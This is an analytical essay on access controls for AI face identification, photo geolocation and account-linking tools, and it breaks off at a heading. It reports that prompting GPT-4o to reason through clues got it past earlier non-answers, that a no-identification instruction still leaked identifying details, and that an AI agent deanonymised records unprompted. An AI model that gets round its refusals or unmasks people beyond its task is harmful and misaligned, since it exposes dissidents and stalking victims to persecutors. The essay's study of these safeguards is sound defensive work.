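# Telling legitimate investigators from persecutors: controls on access to identification and location tools

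## Investigators, persecutors and the tools they share

Identification and location tools are computer systems that work out who a person is, or where they are or were, from indirect traces. Identification tools can name someone from traces such as their face, voice or writing. Location tools can use clues such as the buildings, plants or shadows in a picture to work out where it was taken. Police use both to find kidnapped children, and security services use both to find dissidents. Access controls are the rules and mechanisms that determine who may use these tools, for what, and on what conditions.

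A photograph shows a person beside a window, with a brick chimney, a strip of road and half a shop sign visible through the glass. A detective might upload it to a geolocation tool because the person is a twelve-year-old who vanished last week. A security service officer might upload a photograph taken at the same window because the person in it is a journalist who fled the officer's country and kept writing. The tool returns the same street to both. If each of them first crops out the person, the two files are also nearly identical.

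Investigators do crop people out of images before sharing them. Europol, the European Union's police agency, publishes censored extracts from images of child abuse and asks the public to identify where they were taken. In *Creating Impact* (2020), the open-source investigation group Bellingcat described how its volunteers located one extract, which showed an industrial chimney stack with the shadow of a small tree on it and no sign of the abuse. Europol thought the picture came from a Russian-speaking country, and the volunteers estimated from the shadow that the sun stood about 57 degrees above the horizon. The sun never climbs that high over Saint Petersburg, so they next searched for boiler houses in Moscow and found the match in a northern district.

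The security officer has real counterparts too. In 2021 US prosecutors charged an Iranian intelligence officer and three other people over a plot to kidnap Masih Alinejad, an Iranian journalist living in Brooklyn. According to a summary of the indictment by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Iranian agents hired a private investigator who repeatedly watched her home and monitored social media to follow her movements. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Iranian spy, 3 others charged in alleged plot* (2021) that the officer had a graphic of her beside two other exiles. Iran seized one of those two, a journalist based in Paris, and executed him. The Committee to Protect Journalists reported in *Jamal Khashoggi* (2026) that more and more journalists in exile ask it for help because their home governments still put them at risk.

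Software now does much of the work in both jobs. Learning to identify where a photograph was taken can take a specialist years. GeoSpy, a tool from the Boston firm Graylark Technologies, can identify the location in seconds, according to *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use*, by the technology news site 404 Media. Members of the public had access for months, and some of them asked for help stalking particular women. Graylark's founder pushed back against those requests, and the company closed public access after 404 Media contacted him. The Miami-Dade Sheriff's Office and the Los Angeles Police Department have bought access for criminal investigations, according to internal police emails in 404 Media's *Cops Are Buying 'GeoSpy', an AI That Geolocates Photos in Seconds*.

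Those stalkers revealed their intent by writing down what they wanted. A competent security officer persecuting someone would type the same things as a detective. The two would then differ only in facts outside the tool: who is asking, on whose behalf, under what authority, and what will happen to the person once found.

### What makes a use legitimate

Human-rights law has a six-part test for whether a search for a person is legitimate, developed for state surveillance in general. A published law must allow the search (a basis in law), and the search must serve a purpose that a state may properly pursue, such as solving a crime or saving a life (a legitimate aim). The agency must need the search for that purpose, with no less intrusive method that would work (necessity), and the intrusion must not outweigh the gain (proportionality). Someone outside the agency must be able to refuse or review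 the search (independent oversight). Anyone the agency wrongs must be able to complain to a body that can put things right (a remedy).

The detective can easily show a legitimate aim and necessity, but she can still fail the other tests, for instance by running all the child's classmates through the same tool and keeping the results. The security officer fails on the aim, because a state should not punish people for criticizing it, and good paperwork on the other points doesn't change that.

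A Moscow case shows how the test applies. Glukhin held a peaceful one-man demonstration without notifying the authorities, a minor offence in Russia. Police used facial recognition first to identify him from photographs and a video on the messaging service Telegram, and then to locate and arrest him on the underground. In *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that using the technology this way against peaceful protesters can deter others from speaking and assembling. On the free-speech complaint, the Court found the interference unnecessary, even assuming that it had a basis in Russian law and the legitimate aim of preventing disorder. It also held that processing his data in this way was not "necessary in a democratic society". *The Data Brief*, a commentary from the London barristers 5 Essex Chambers, quotes the Court's criticism that Russia had pointed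 to no authorisation procedure, supervision or available remedy.

The six questions cannot be reduced to whether local law allowed an investigation, because a government intent on persecution can write the law first. Russia's law on "undesirable organisations" makes it a crime to carry on the activities of a listed group, so an investigator who unmasks the group's members is acting lawfully under a statute that the European Court of Human Rights later found incompatible with the European Convention on Human Rights. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty in this area, forbids "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, has interpreted "arbitrary" interference as something that can include interference permitted by national law. The treaty's privacy article does not explicitly list permitted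 limits, so *The right to privacy in the digital age* (2014), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), draws them from earlier expert principles on restricting rights, the Committee's practice and case law.

Companies that sell to the police tend to treat legal authorisation as sufficient. Cellebrite, an Israeli firm whose equipment extracts data from locked phones, says it designs its tools only for "legally sanctioned investigations" under a warrant or the local equivalent. Citizen Lab, a Toronto research group, rejects that defence in *Russia Breaks Into Human Rights Activist’s Phone With Cellebrite*, which examines the prosecution of the activist Andrey Pivovarov under the law on undesirable organisations. It wants vendors to consider whether an agency picks its cases in line with international standards, as well as whether legal procedures exist. The vendor's position has some merit.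 A company can check that a warrant exists but is badly placed to retry the case behind it, and few people would want software firms deciding which prosecutions are just. But these difficulties support judging the agency once, before the sale, rather than making no judgement at all.

### Three wrong users

An impostor falsely claims to be an authorised investigator. Impostors are hard to spot because providers rarely meet their customers and rely on emails, scans and web forms, all of which can be forged. *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement whose status reports mentioned operators posing as US immigration officials to intimidate a dissident, and presenting forged US county court papers to a social media platform in the hope of a takedown. The evidence for both is the user's own account. Separately, scammers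 who were very likely in Cambodia used OpenAI's models to make a fake New York State Bar Association membership card. None of these people was applying for a location tool, but a provider of one would ask to see documents like a court order and a professional card.

A rogue official is a genuine official who uses a tool for private or other ends that the agency's rules forbid. The official has a real badge, a real login and a long history of proper searches, so one search for a former girlfriend looks like the hundreds of searches for suspects around it. Borrowed credentials make it harder still to tell who is searching. In August 2025, 404 Media reported that federal agents had used a local officer's password for immigration surveillance through cameras from Flock, a maker of number-plate readers.

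A persecuting institution is a genuine agency that uses its powers, often lawfully under its own law, against people for their politics, identity, reporting or belief. It passes an identity check because it is a real agency, and its searches can have a supervisor's approval and complete paperwork. The same agency may also look for missing children, so its record can contain plenty of honest work. The ChatGPT user OpenAI described was part of something like this. The user referred to more than 100 tactics to "identify, pressure, disrupt, and silence dissidents and critics", and one report claimed 300 operators in a single province.

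Such institutions exist well beyond a few notorious states. An Amnesty International report, cited in a Committee to Protect Journalists statement in allAfrica's *Morocco* (2026), documents Moroccan intelligence services using spyware against journalists and human-rights defenders. Mexico holds competitive elections, yet *Persecution by Other Means* (Freeman, 2026) discusses a report that finds grounds to investigate its government's conduct towards journalists between 2018 and 2024 as the crime of persecution.

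A persecuting institution can also act through other people. ClearanceJobs (2021) reports that in June 2020 the Iranian officer in the Alinejad case sought private investigators to watch three people in Canada and the United Kingdom. He gave them false reasons, and they delivered photographs of the targets' homes and movements. A provider that checked those investigators would have found that they were genuine professionals, who quite possibly believed the reasons they gave. The Washington Times (2022) covered a cruder case, in which US prosecutors said a man posing as an art dealer helped put cameras and GPS trackers on a dissident's car and workplace while a defendant in China watched the feed.

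### Investigators without a badge

Many people outside the police do investigative work for the same reasons officers do, so limiting access to police, though simpler, would shut them out. In March 2026 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, announced in *Child seen in sex abuse videos identified after researcher spots school badge* that its analysts had identified a girl from a picture of her school uniform, years after first seeing her in abuse material in 2020. Bellingcat's volunteers worked on about 25 of Europol's cases and identified 12 places and objects. Police investigators also rely on outsiders. SigmaLive's *Dark web investigation led to girl’s rescue from years of abuse* describes a case in which US investigators had narrowed their search to about 40,000 people across 29 states when one of them telephoned a brick trade association about the wall in a girl's bedroom.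 The association sent the photograph to its experts, and the bricks led investigators to the child.

Public tips have led to far fewer identifications than police work. At the time of the Europol notice in CyberAlert's *Global Europol taskforce identifies 18 child victims of sexual abuse*, 27,000 public submissions had led to 23 identified children and five prosecutions. Europol's specialist taskforces led to 1,190 identified victims between 2014 and 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol identifies 12 children amid over 300 exploitation datasets analysed*. So child protection alone makes only a moderate case for widening access to identification and location tools.

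The better argument against a police-only rule is that no police force will open some investigations, because the suspect is the state. Journalists and human-rights researchers do this work, and they need to establish where a video of a shooting comes from or who gave the order. Defence lawyers need the same tools to check a prosecution's claim that a photograph places their client at a scene. Exiled critics can be investigators too. An exiled Malian journalist named Dembélé told a conference that he still reports on West Africa partly with AI geolocation tools, according to GIJN. A police-only rule could give the state he left access to such tools while denying it to him.

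However, anyone can claim to be a journalist. No court authorises a reporter's search in advance, and a government that issued press cards would be choosing its own critics. Bellingcat itself raised the need to prevent vigilante justice as public campaigns grow. The human-rights test also applies primarily to states, so it carries over imperfectly. A newspaper can be judged on aim, necessity and proportionality, but independent oversight is limited to an editor beforehand and the courts afterwards. That is less oversight than a detective in a well-run system faces, though more than a secret police force does. On balance, these users belong among the legitimate investigators, and a provider has to recognise them by their work and by whom they answer to. They can already use a free tool from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that finds places on a public map from a written description,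 as DW Innovation's *Geolocation Tool SPOT* explains, though they still have to identify the clues themselves.

### The controls and their two errors

Providers and governments have a handful of ways to sort these people, and most real schemes combine several.

- A know-your-customer check (KYC) means verifying who a customer is, and on whose behalf they act, before and during service. It bears mainly on impostors and on proxies such as the private investigators above.
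- Agency vetting means judging whether the body and the state behind a user are likely to abuse the tool.
- A warrant is permission for a specific search or act of surveillance, which a judge or other authority outside the investigating body gives in advance. Wiretap law is the usual model.
- Use-case vetting means approving or refusing access according to the stated purpose or the particular request.
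- An audit log is a record of who used a tool, when, on whom and for what stated reason, which somebody keeps for later review. It bears mainly on rogue officials.

How effective these controls are depends on where the software runs. A hosted tool runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can monitor its use and switch it off. A shipped tool runs on the customer's machines, and the provider may never learn what the customer did with it. The ChatGPT user in the OpenAI case claimed that colleagues had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, language models that anyone can download and run locally. OpenAI could ban the account but could not see that other work.

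Every control lets some persecutors through (false acceptance) and turns away some legitimate investigators (false refusal). Because most applicants for a police tool are probably legitimate, even a good check can refuse more legitimate investigators than persecutors. In an invented example, 1,000 people apply, 20 of them persecutors, and the check refuses 90% of the persecutors and 5% of everyone else. It stops 18 persecutors, lets 2 in, and turns away 49 legitimate investigators, so nearly three quarters of its refusals are mistakes.

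Whether that is a bad result depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A security service that is wrongly accepted can run thousands of searches, and the people it finds may end up like the journalist from Paris. A detective who is wrongly refused can often turn to a specialist or a rival product, so the usual harm is delay, though delay can be disastrous when a child is missing. A refused persecutor may also have alternatives, which is a reason to ask how much refusals prevent before tolerating many wrongful ones.

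### The nearest precedents

Long before AI could work out where a photograph was taken, states were buying other powerful tools for watching particular people. Spyware is software that secretly takes over a phone and copies what is on it. The best-known product is Pegasus, from the Israeli firm NSO. An export licence is a government's permission to sell a controlled product to a particular foreign buyer. Lawful interception is the set of legal and technical arrangements by which telecom operators give the state access to communications. These are the closest precedents for identification and location tools because in each a private company gives a state the means to watch a person on the assurance that the person is a criminal, and someone has to decide whether to believe that assurance.

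The spyware and wiretap precedents have a long record, much of it poor. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 entities across 42 countries in the spyware market, and *Tackling Spyware Abuse* (Amirfar, 2026) still calls for binding, enforceable rules. Spyware and wiretaps also differ legally from a photo-location service because they break into something private, which many legal systems allow only with special permission. A location tool may need only a picture that its target posted publicly.

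## Choosing which capabilities to restrict

The law often does not prevent such a search, so the provider has to decide which capabilities to restrict. A restriction justifies the burden on honest users only if the capability works well enough to do harm and the people the restriction blocks cannot easily get the same result elsewhere.

### How well current systems work

General-purpose AI models now locate ordinary photographs better than most people can. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, October 2026) tested two of them on 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, after removing famous landmarks and anything that gave the place away directly. Each model first listed clues such as signs, road markings and plants, then used web searches to narrow the location from country to street. Google's Gemini-3-Flash located 26% of the photographs to within 1 km, 58% to within 25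 km and 79% to within 200 km. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini located 17%, 48% and 67% to within the same distances. Gemini's median error was 9 km, but its mean error was 521 km because a few guesses were thousands of kilometres out. Locating each photograph cost less than 20 cents.

Amateurs did much worse than AI models in *GeoAgent*, an August 2026 test by Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues. It used 1,200 Street View locations in 100 cities and let the player turn and move along the road. Gemini 3.0 Flash named the right city 50% of the time, and GPT-5 Mini named the right country 81% of the time. Six volunteers with beginner or intermediate experience of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations from Street View, got the city right 7% of the time and the country 37%.

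Top GeoGuessr players still outperform the best AI models. In November 2026, *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 42 rounds from GeoGuessr world finals. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points out of 5,000, equivalent to an error of about 207 km. The better finalist in each round averaged 4,770, equivalent to about 70 km. The finalists had one minute per round, while the models could take up to 40 steps. On a separate set of questions, the five strongest models named the country 82–89% of the time but the street only 27–45% of the time, though just 11 questions asked for a street.

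A photograph is easier to place in the right country than on the right street because it nearly always shows some sky and plants but may have no legible sign. Shi and colleagues found that signs appeared in 69% of the photographs Gemini placed within 1 km, while its less precise successes relied mostly on vegetation, climate and the general type of landscape.

Specialised software recognises faces better than general models do. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2025) found in *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Face Recognition* that general models lag behind dedicated systems when a match has to be highly reliable. *Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models for Heterogeneous Face Recognition* (2026) reports the same gap when the two pictures come from different kinds of camera.

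The main public test of dedicated systems comes from NIST, the US standards agency. These systems search a gallery of known people for the person in a new photograph. NIST (2021) measures misses, where the right person is in the gallery but the software fails to return them, and false alarms, where the person is not in the gallery but the software returns somebody. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French vendor, announced top results in the latest round. The largest search covered 12 million identities, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results*, and the firm's errors on visa and border photographs had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry. The 40% figure comes from the vendor and is relative, so it doesn't show how many errors remain.

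The third ability is linking anonymous writing or accounts to a person. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, February 2026) reports a test on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers removed the names and links and gave a description of each user to an AI agent with web search. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for 86. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

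They also ran the search in reverse, starting with a known person and looking for that person's account among about 89,000. One model summarised each account's posts, a second system ranked the summaries by similarity to the person's profile, and further models compared the best candidates and rated their confidence. At a confidence threshold where 99% of reported matches were correct, the system found 45% of the accounts, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the best-known older method. These users were easier to find than most because they had openly linked their accounts and so had not been trying to hide.

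In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) tested 15 model set-ups in October 2026 on 822 invented interviews, each built from public facts about a real person. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47–48% of the interviews. Among the answers that the six strongest set-ups marked as highly confident, 89–97% were correct, so a user could also tell which answers to trust.

Account linking can also happen when nobody asks for it. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (March 2026), Ko, Jeong and colleagues gave agents ordinary analysis tasks on anonymised records alongside other records with names. Claude 4.5 linked the records to the right person in 16 of 20 cases without being asked to identify anyone. The researchers also gave a Gemini agent 40 anonymised search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006, and it identified 10 people whose identities they could confirm from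 public evidence.

High accuracy in a test can still mean many wrong names in use. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the share of reported matches that are correct:

precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of searched accounts whose owner is in the database. T is how often the tool finds the right owner for those accounts, and M is how often it names the wrong one. F is how often it names somebody for an account whose owner isn't in the database. Suppose, for illustration, that T is 50%, M is 5% and F is 1%. If every owner is in the database, 91% of the reported names are right. If only one owner in a hundred is, about 32% are right, and about two in three people named did not write the account's posts. A stricter threshold for naming someone helps. Lermen and colleagues estimated that even if only one account in 10,000 had a match, their system could find 9% of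 the matches with 90% of its reports correct. The same arithmetic applies to searching a crowd for a wanted face.

### The test of added power

Restricting a tool takes away only what the refused person could not do without it. Someone turned away by a hosted service might use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They might also use a specialist product such as GeoSpy or a commercial face-search site, which compares an uploaded face with pictures collected from the web. A stalker who knows the victim's full name may not need a photograph, and might buy the address from a data broker instead.

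For account linking, open-weight models have caught up with many closed ones. Two of the five best set-ups in Wen and Li's test were open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash. Removing web search does not solve the problem, because three open-weight models still named 15–28% of the people from what they had learned in training. The test left out some newer closed models, so the best closed systems may be ahead. But if a provider blocked account linking in its own product, a competent programmer could still assemble a tool for it from free parts.

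Open models lag further behind in location, and the gap depends on how precise the answer must be. Mukherjee and colleagues also gave the models four still views of each place instead of letting them move around.

| Model | Right country | Right city |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Mini (closed) | 80% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash (closed) | 66% | 40% |
| Llama 4 Scout (open) | 60% | 21% |
| Geo-R1 7B (open, specialised) | 63% | 18% |
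| Gemma 3 27B (open) | 37% | 13% |

The best open models scored about three quarters as high as the best closed model on countries and about half as high on cities. Geo-R1 ran on a single consumer graphics card and beat the volunteers, even though they could move around. Newer open models probably come closer, since *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) already included Llama 4 Scout in its tests.

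A rule aimed only at specialist location software would miss some of the strongest tools. In *Where or Who?* (November 2026), Jiang, Zhang and colleagues found that specialised research systems owed part of their high scores to a flaw in the tests. In four of five standard benchmarks, 56–98% of the test pictures came from photographers whose other pictures were in the reference data, so a system could recognise a photographer's camera and habits and guess that person's usual region. When the researchers removed this overlap from a street-view benchmark, the previous leader's accuracy in identifying the country fell from 73% to 47%, and two general models, Gemini-3.8-Flash and GPT-6.1-Sol, took first and second place. The comparison covered research systems and left out commercial products like GeoSpy. The same overlap would help a security officer who already holds location-tagged pictures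 by the person who took the picture being searched.

Users can also make a general model more capable by giving it better instructions or tools. GPT-5-mini placed 8% of the photographs within 1 km when Shi and colleagues simply asked it for a location, and 17% when they gave it two-step instructions. *GEO-Detective* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added reverse image search and other tools, which improved country-level accuracy by over 11%. So a provider will overestimate how much a restriction takes away from users if it compares its product with a rival model's answer to a simple question.

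Face-matching software cannot name a stranger without a gallery of named faces to search, and a police force's mugshots are much harder to copy than a model. Access to the gallery is therefore the natural thing to control. None of these studies measured commercial face-search sites or data brokers, so any estimate of how much protection a face restriction adds while those services remain available is guesswork. The restriction may add very little for someone with many pictures online and a lot for someone with almost none.

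### Refuse, blur or leave open

A provider can refuse everyone, leave the ability open, or give everyone a coarse answer and vetted users a precise one.

Refusing everyone is hard to enforce. In Luo and colleagues' test on 500 photographs from California, GPT-4o gave a usable address for 13% of the pictures when simply asked where the place was. When the researchers told it to reason through the visual clues first, it gave an address for 74% of the pictures it had previously not answered. Wen and Li took 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the interviewee, and added a standing instruction not to identify people. Average accuracy across 12 set-ups fell from 75% to 22%. Accuracy fell to zero in two set-ups but rose slightly for Llama 4 Maverick. Of the answers that withheld the name, 58% still described the person's job, institution or other distinguishing details,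 which a user could paste into a search engine.

Refusing a capability to everyone also blocks legitimate investigators. Refusal makes most sense for naming strangers from their faces in a general chatbot, where few users have a good reason to ask and those who do can use a dedicated system with its own controls. Leaving a capability open makes most sense where it gives users almost no added power, and naming the country in a street photograph comes close to that.

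The coarse answer is the most interesting option because it lets a provider choose how precise to be. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) varies precision with the picture, using three levels: no location or something vaguer than a country, a country or city, and an exact place. A famous landmark can get an exact answer, while a private home should get a much vaguer one. Four small open models did badly at this without help. Compared with levels chosen by human annotators, Qwen3.5-4B revealed too much in 44% of its answers and too little in 9%. Adjusting the model's internal activity as it wrote cut over-disclosure to 31% and raised under-disclosure to 11%. Retraining the model cut over-disclosure further, to 13%, but raised under-disclosure to 23%.

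That trade-off matters more because a picture's content isn't enough to determine whether a tool should locate it. This approach should treat the photograph from the child's bedroom as among the most private, but the detective needs it located to the street. A rule based on what pictures show therefore needs an exception based on who is asking, which is the reason for vetted access.

If a provider gives correct locations but caps their precision, the cap affects some users more than others. The provider could cap its answers at a circle with a radius of 1 km, which covers about 3 square kilometres, at one with a radius of 25 km, which covers nearly 2,000, or at the name of the country.

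| Answer | Stalker looking for a former partner who moved away | Journalist checking the caption on a war photograph | Detective looking for a missing child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 km | Loses little: he can walk the streets until the view matches | Loses little: she can compare the buildings with satellite images | Loses little: she can send officers to knock on doors |
| Within 25 km | Loses the neighbourhood, but learns which city to go to | Can often confirm the area, but may not know which side of a front line it is on | Knows which local force to call, but has to search a whole city |
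| Country | Loses almost everything, unless the country was the secret | Can expose a picture from a different war, but cannot confirm the town | Knows which national police to contact and little else |

The journalist loses least because she starts with a claim to test. She could do much of her work with a tool that checked only whether a photograph fits a place she names. A provider would have to limit the number of guesses, or a stalker could try every district in turn. The journalist also has reason to be cautious about the results, because Mukherjee and colleagues found large differences in the models' performance between developed and developing regions. Average accuracy may therefore be a poor guide to how well the models locate a picture from a particular war.

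The detective loses most, because a day's delay may matter more to her than to anyone else. She has to start from the coarse answer and search manually, as Bellingcat's volunteers did for Europol.

The stalker can do the same manual search, and he has only one person to find, so a 25 km limit on precision slows him down but may not stop him. The limit does more against an agency with 10,000 photographs of protesters, which would have to finish 10,000 searches by hand. For someone hiding from a violent partner, even revealing the right city may be too much.

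By Shi and colleagues' figures, Gemini-3-Flash would place 58 out of 100 ordinary photographs within 25 km of where they were taken, and 26 of those within 1 km. A 25 km cap today would therefore hide a correct neighbourhood in about a quarter of cases and leave a correct city-sized area in more than half. The cap has to cover the explanation as well as the coordinates, because an answer that gives only the city but mentions a half-visible shop sign gives the user something to search for next.

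### Whether restriction helps when substitutes exist

One view is that restrictions now mainly burden honest people, since every refusal hinders someone legitimate and may not stop a persecutor. A detective applies under her own name and waits, while a security service experiments with downloaded models, as the ChatGPT user in OpenAI's report said colleagues had done. Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can block account linking, because their method splits the job into summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks like ordinary work.

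The opposing view is that most harm depends on cost and convenience. A point from Lermen and colleagues also supports this view. Their system uses the same signals a skilled investigator would notice, but at a lower price. At $1 to $4 each, unmasking attempts on 10,000 accounts would cost $10,000 to $40,000. If a human investigator needed three hours per account, the same job would take 30,000 hours, or about 15 years of full-time work. If low cost created the threat, raising the cost should reduce it. Convenience matters too, because many of the stalkers who used GeoSpy's public website would probably never have set up a model on their own computer. Some may have moved to a general chatbot when the site closed to them, but extra steps put others off.

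Both views are right about different users. Restriction can do a fair amount against impulsive individuals and small-time abusers, who use whatever is easiest. It does much less against a state with engineers, unless the state needs something it cannot download. The case for restriction is therefore strongest for street-level location in private scenes, where the best closed models still seem to be ahead, and for large face galleries, which their owners can keep to themselves. It is weak for country-level location. For account linking, controls on individual requests will miss many of them, so it is better to limit volume. Lermen and colleagues suggest that platforms limit how fast anyone can collect user data, detect automated scraping and restrict bulk exports. Those limits would barely affect an investigator tracing one anonymous threat, but they would hinder someone trying to unmask a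 whole forum.

These judgements will all soon be out of date. On Wen and Li's 143 interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) named the right person 42% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) did so 95% of the time at its highest reasoning setting. A provider that restricts a capability because rivals cannot match it should repeat the comparison every few months, using the best instructions and tools available to outsiders, and lift the restriction if it no longer protects anyone.

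## Checking who is asking

A provider that gives street-level answers only to approved users has to decide whom to approve. Banks have long had a similar problem, because a money launderer's paperwork can look just like an honest customer's. Most proposals for checking AI users borrow the banks' procedure and its name, know-your-customer (KYC).

### How banks check customers

A bank first collects the customer's name, date of birth, address and an identity number, and compares them with a passport or independent records. If the customer is a company, the bank then looks for the real owners. A 2016 US Treasury rule required banks to identify anyone with a stake of 25% or more, plus one person who runs the company. Next the bank asks what the account is for and gives the customer a risk rating. A currency exchange with owners abroad gets a heavier check than a dentist's practice. From then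 on, the bank compares payments with what the customer said to expect, reports suspicious ones to the authorities and updates its records.

For a location tool, the equivalent of checking a customer's real owner is checking the client the customer works for. In the Alinejad case, the private investigators were genuine, but their client was an Iranian intelligence officer. A provider would have had to ask whom they were working for and then check that person too.

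Customer checks in finance have a poor record. For *Global Shell Games* (2012), the political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman emailed firms in 182 countries that set up companies for clients, posing as customers who wanted a company that nobody could trace to them. In 48% of the replies the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22% it asked for no identity documents at all. These firms are not banks, but their customers can open bank accounts in the names of the companies they buy. Continuing review has also failed. When TD Bank pleaded guilty to US money-laundering charges in 2024, prosecutors said it had left 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored for about six years.

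The UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that authorities seize less than 1% of the criminal money that passes through the financial system. That figure doesn't count the crimes that banks' customer checks deterred, which could be many or few. The harm to honest customers is easier to see. In a 2017 survey by the Charity & Security Network, a US group that represents non-profits, about two-thirds of American non-profits working abroad reported trouble with their banks. These non-profits are similar to the human-rights groups that would apply for a location tool.

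A bank can sometimes freeze money before it leaves the account, but a provider cannot take back an address once the user has read it. Providers therefore have to rely more on checking users before giving them access.

### Proposals for AI

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, starts from a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone trying to make a virus harder for the immune system to detect. The proposed system has four parts:

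- Experts sort sensitive topics into categories by risk.
- The provider decides what proof a user needs for each category.
- Software classifies each answer as the model produces it.
- If the user lacks the right proof, the system refuses and explains which check would unlock the answer. In doubtful cases it can answer but keep a fuller record.

For medium risks, an outside service would check the user's identity, at a one-time cost of under $2 per user. For high risks, the user would need a professional certificate, such as a government permit to handle dangerous pathogens.

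For photographs, the scheme might let anyone learn the country, require identification before naming a city, and require proof of investigative work before naming a street. The last step is difficult because people who find other people have no general equivalent of biologists' safety certificates. Police officers have warrant cards and some countries license private investigators, but reporters often have nothing comparable. Wybitul sees a similar problem in biology, where some countries don't issue the certificates, and suggests manually approving researchers there in the meantime.

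A provider could use the $2 check to verify a million users for less than $2 million. The check does less than its name suggests, since Wybitul expects it mainly to deter abuse and leave a trail for investigators afterwards. Wybitul correctly argues that honest users lose nothing if the provider demands proof only for requests it would otherwise refuse. But general chatbots already answer many location questions for anyone, so putting those answers behind a check would take something away from honest users. Wybitul accepts that this kind of restriction has drawbacks.

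Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) similarly proposes limiting dangerous capabilities to vetted groups of users and particular uses to address misuse. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes that regulators or a standards body, rather than developers, set the levels of access. Anyone could use teaching systems anonymously. Researchers and businesses would register, with identity checks and monitoring that tighten as the system becomes more capable. Only vetted organisations would get the most powerful systems, through a hosted service that records their use and can cut them off.

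Toh and Jain rate each system on its capability, its autonomy, its field, and its declared use and safety record. The strictest of the four ratings sets the level, so a developer cannot escape controls by calling a powerful system educational. Their examples of high-consequence fields include defence, aviation and biological design but not surveillance. A small photo-location model is neither very capable in general nor autonomous, so it could end up in the anonymous level unless the regulator added surveillance to the list.

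### What AI companies require now

The most developed vetted-access programmes at AI companies are for computer security, where a professional testing a client's defences and an attacker make much the same requests. Anthropic and OpenAI both relax some safeguards for approved security workers. Their rules are a useful guide to what a provider could ask of an investigator, who has to establish who they are, where they work, that they have authority to ask, and that nobody else is using their account.

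Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes a check of a person's physical government photo ID, sometimes with a live selfie. Anthropic refuses photocopies, digital IDs and employee badges, so a detective's badge would not be accepted at this stage. This is sensible, because few software companies could recognise a fake badge from an unfamiliar force. OpenAI's programme for individuals also includes a government ID check, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

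Employment is harder to establish. Organisations applying for any of the three levels of access in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* give a legal name, address and registration number. For the higher levels, Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up itself, such as a public registry or a certification directory, and it says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A security-testing firm can show that a recognised trade body has accredited it. A smaller firm without accreditation can offer a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent client reference or piece of work.

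A real employee may be acting alone, so authority needs a separate check. Anthropic requires in-house and government teams that attack their own organisation's systems to confirm that someone in charge of those systems approves each test beforehand. The police equivalent would be a supervisor who confirms that the case exists, or a warrant where the law requires one. 404 Media obtained an October 2024 email in which a Los Angeles police official asked GeoSpy's maker for "one seat/license (me)". That request alone doesn't show whether the department had agreed, though there is nothing improper about one officer trying a product.

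Providers also need to keep other people from using an approved account. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to register a physical security key, a small device needed to sign in. A passkey saved on a phone doesn't count. Members who switch off the extra protection can lose their approval and then have to verify their identity again. Anthropic asks organisations that want its more offensive levels of access to confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their staff use. It also caps the number of approved users at 75 or 25, depending on the level. OpenAI's August 2026 terms for its business programme made customers responsible for everything done with their approved logins and required them to report suspected misuse immediately.

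These checks take time. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its basic level within two days and for its middle level within two weeks, though high demand has slowed middle-level reviews. Reviews for the highest level take longer and have no target. A detective looking for a missing child cannot wait two weeks, so her force would have to enrol before it had a case. Honest users can also lose access through no fault of their own. After fixing a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual accounts and told their owners to apply again, without promising approval.

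OpenAI has a separate application route for governments, but Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports, citing a source, that government applicants go through the same vetting as commercial ones. OpenAI's terms limit government users to lawful, authorised defensive work for an approved government mission. The requirement that work be lawful is a weak limit where a government writes the law to suit itself. OpenAI's current application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, warns that the checks will not prevent all misuse.

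Microsoft lets any customer use its face recognition software to detect that a picture contains a face, but requires registration and vetting before a customer can use it to identify whose face it is. It accepts only customers who deal directly with its account teams, makes them choose from a list of permitted uses, and may ask them to verify their details again later. It has also barred US police departments since June 2020, and its June 2026 guidance keeps that bar in place until there is strong regulation grounded in human rights. The bar applies only to US police departments, so a foreign force would still have to pass the vetting and choose a permitted use, but would not be excluded outright.

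### Criminals who pass as police

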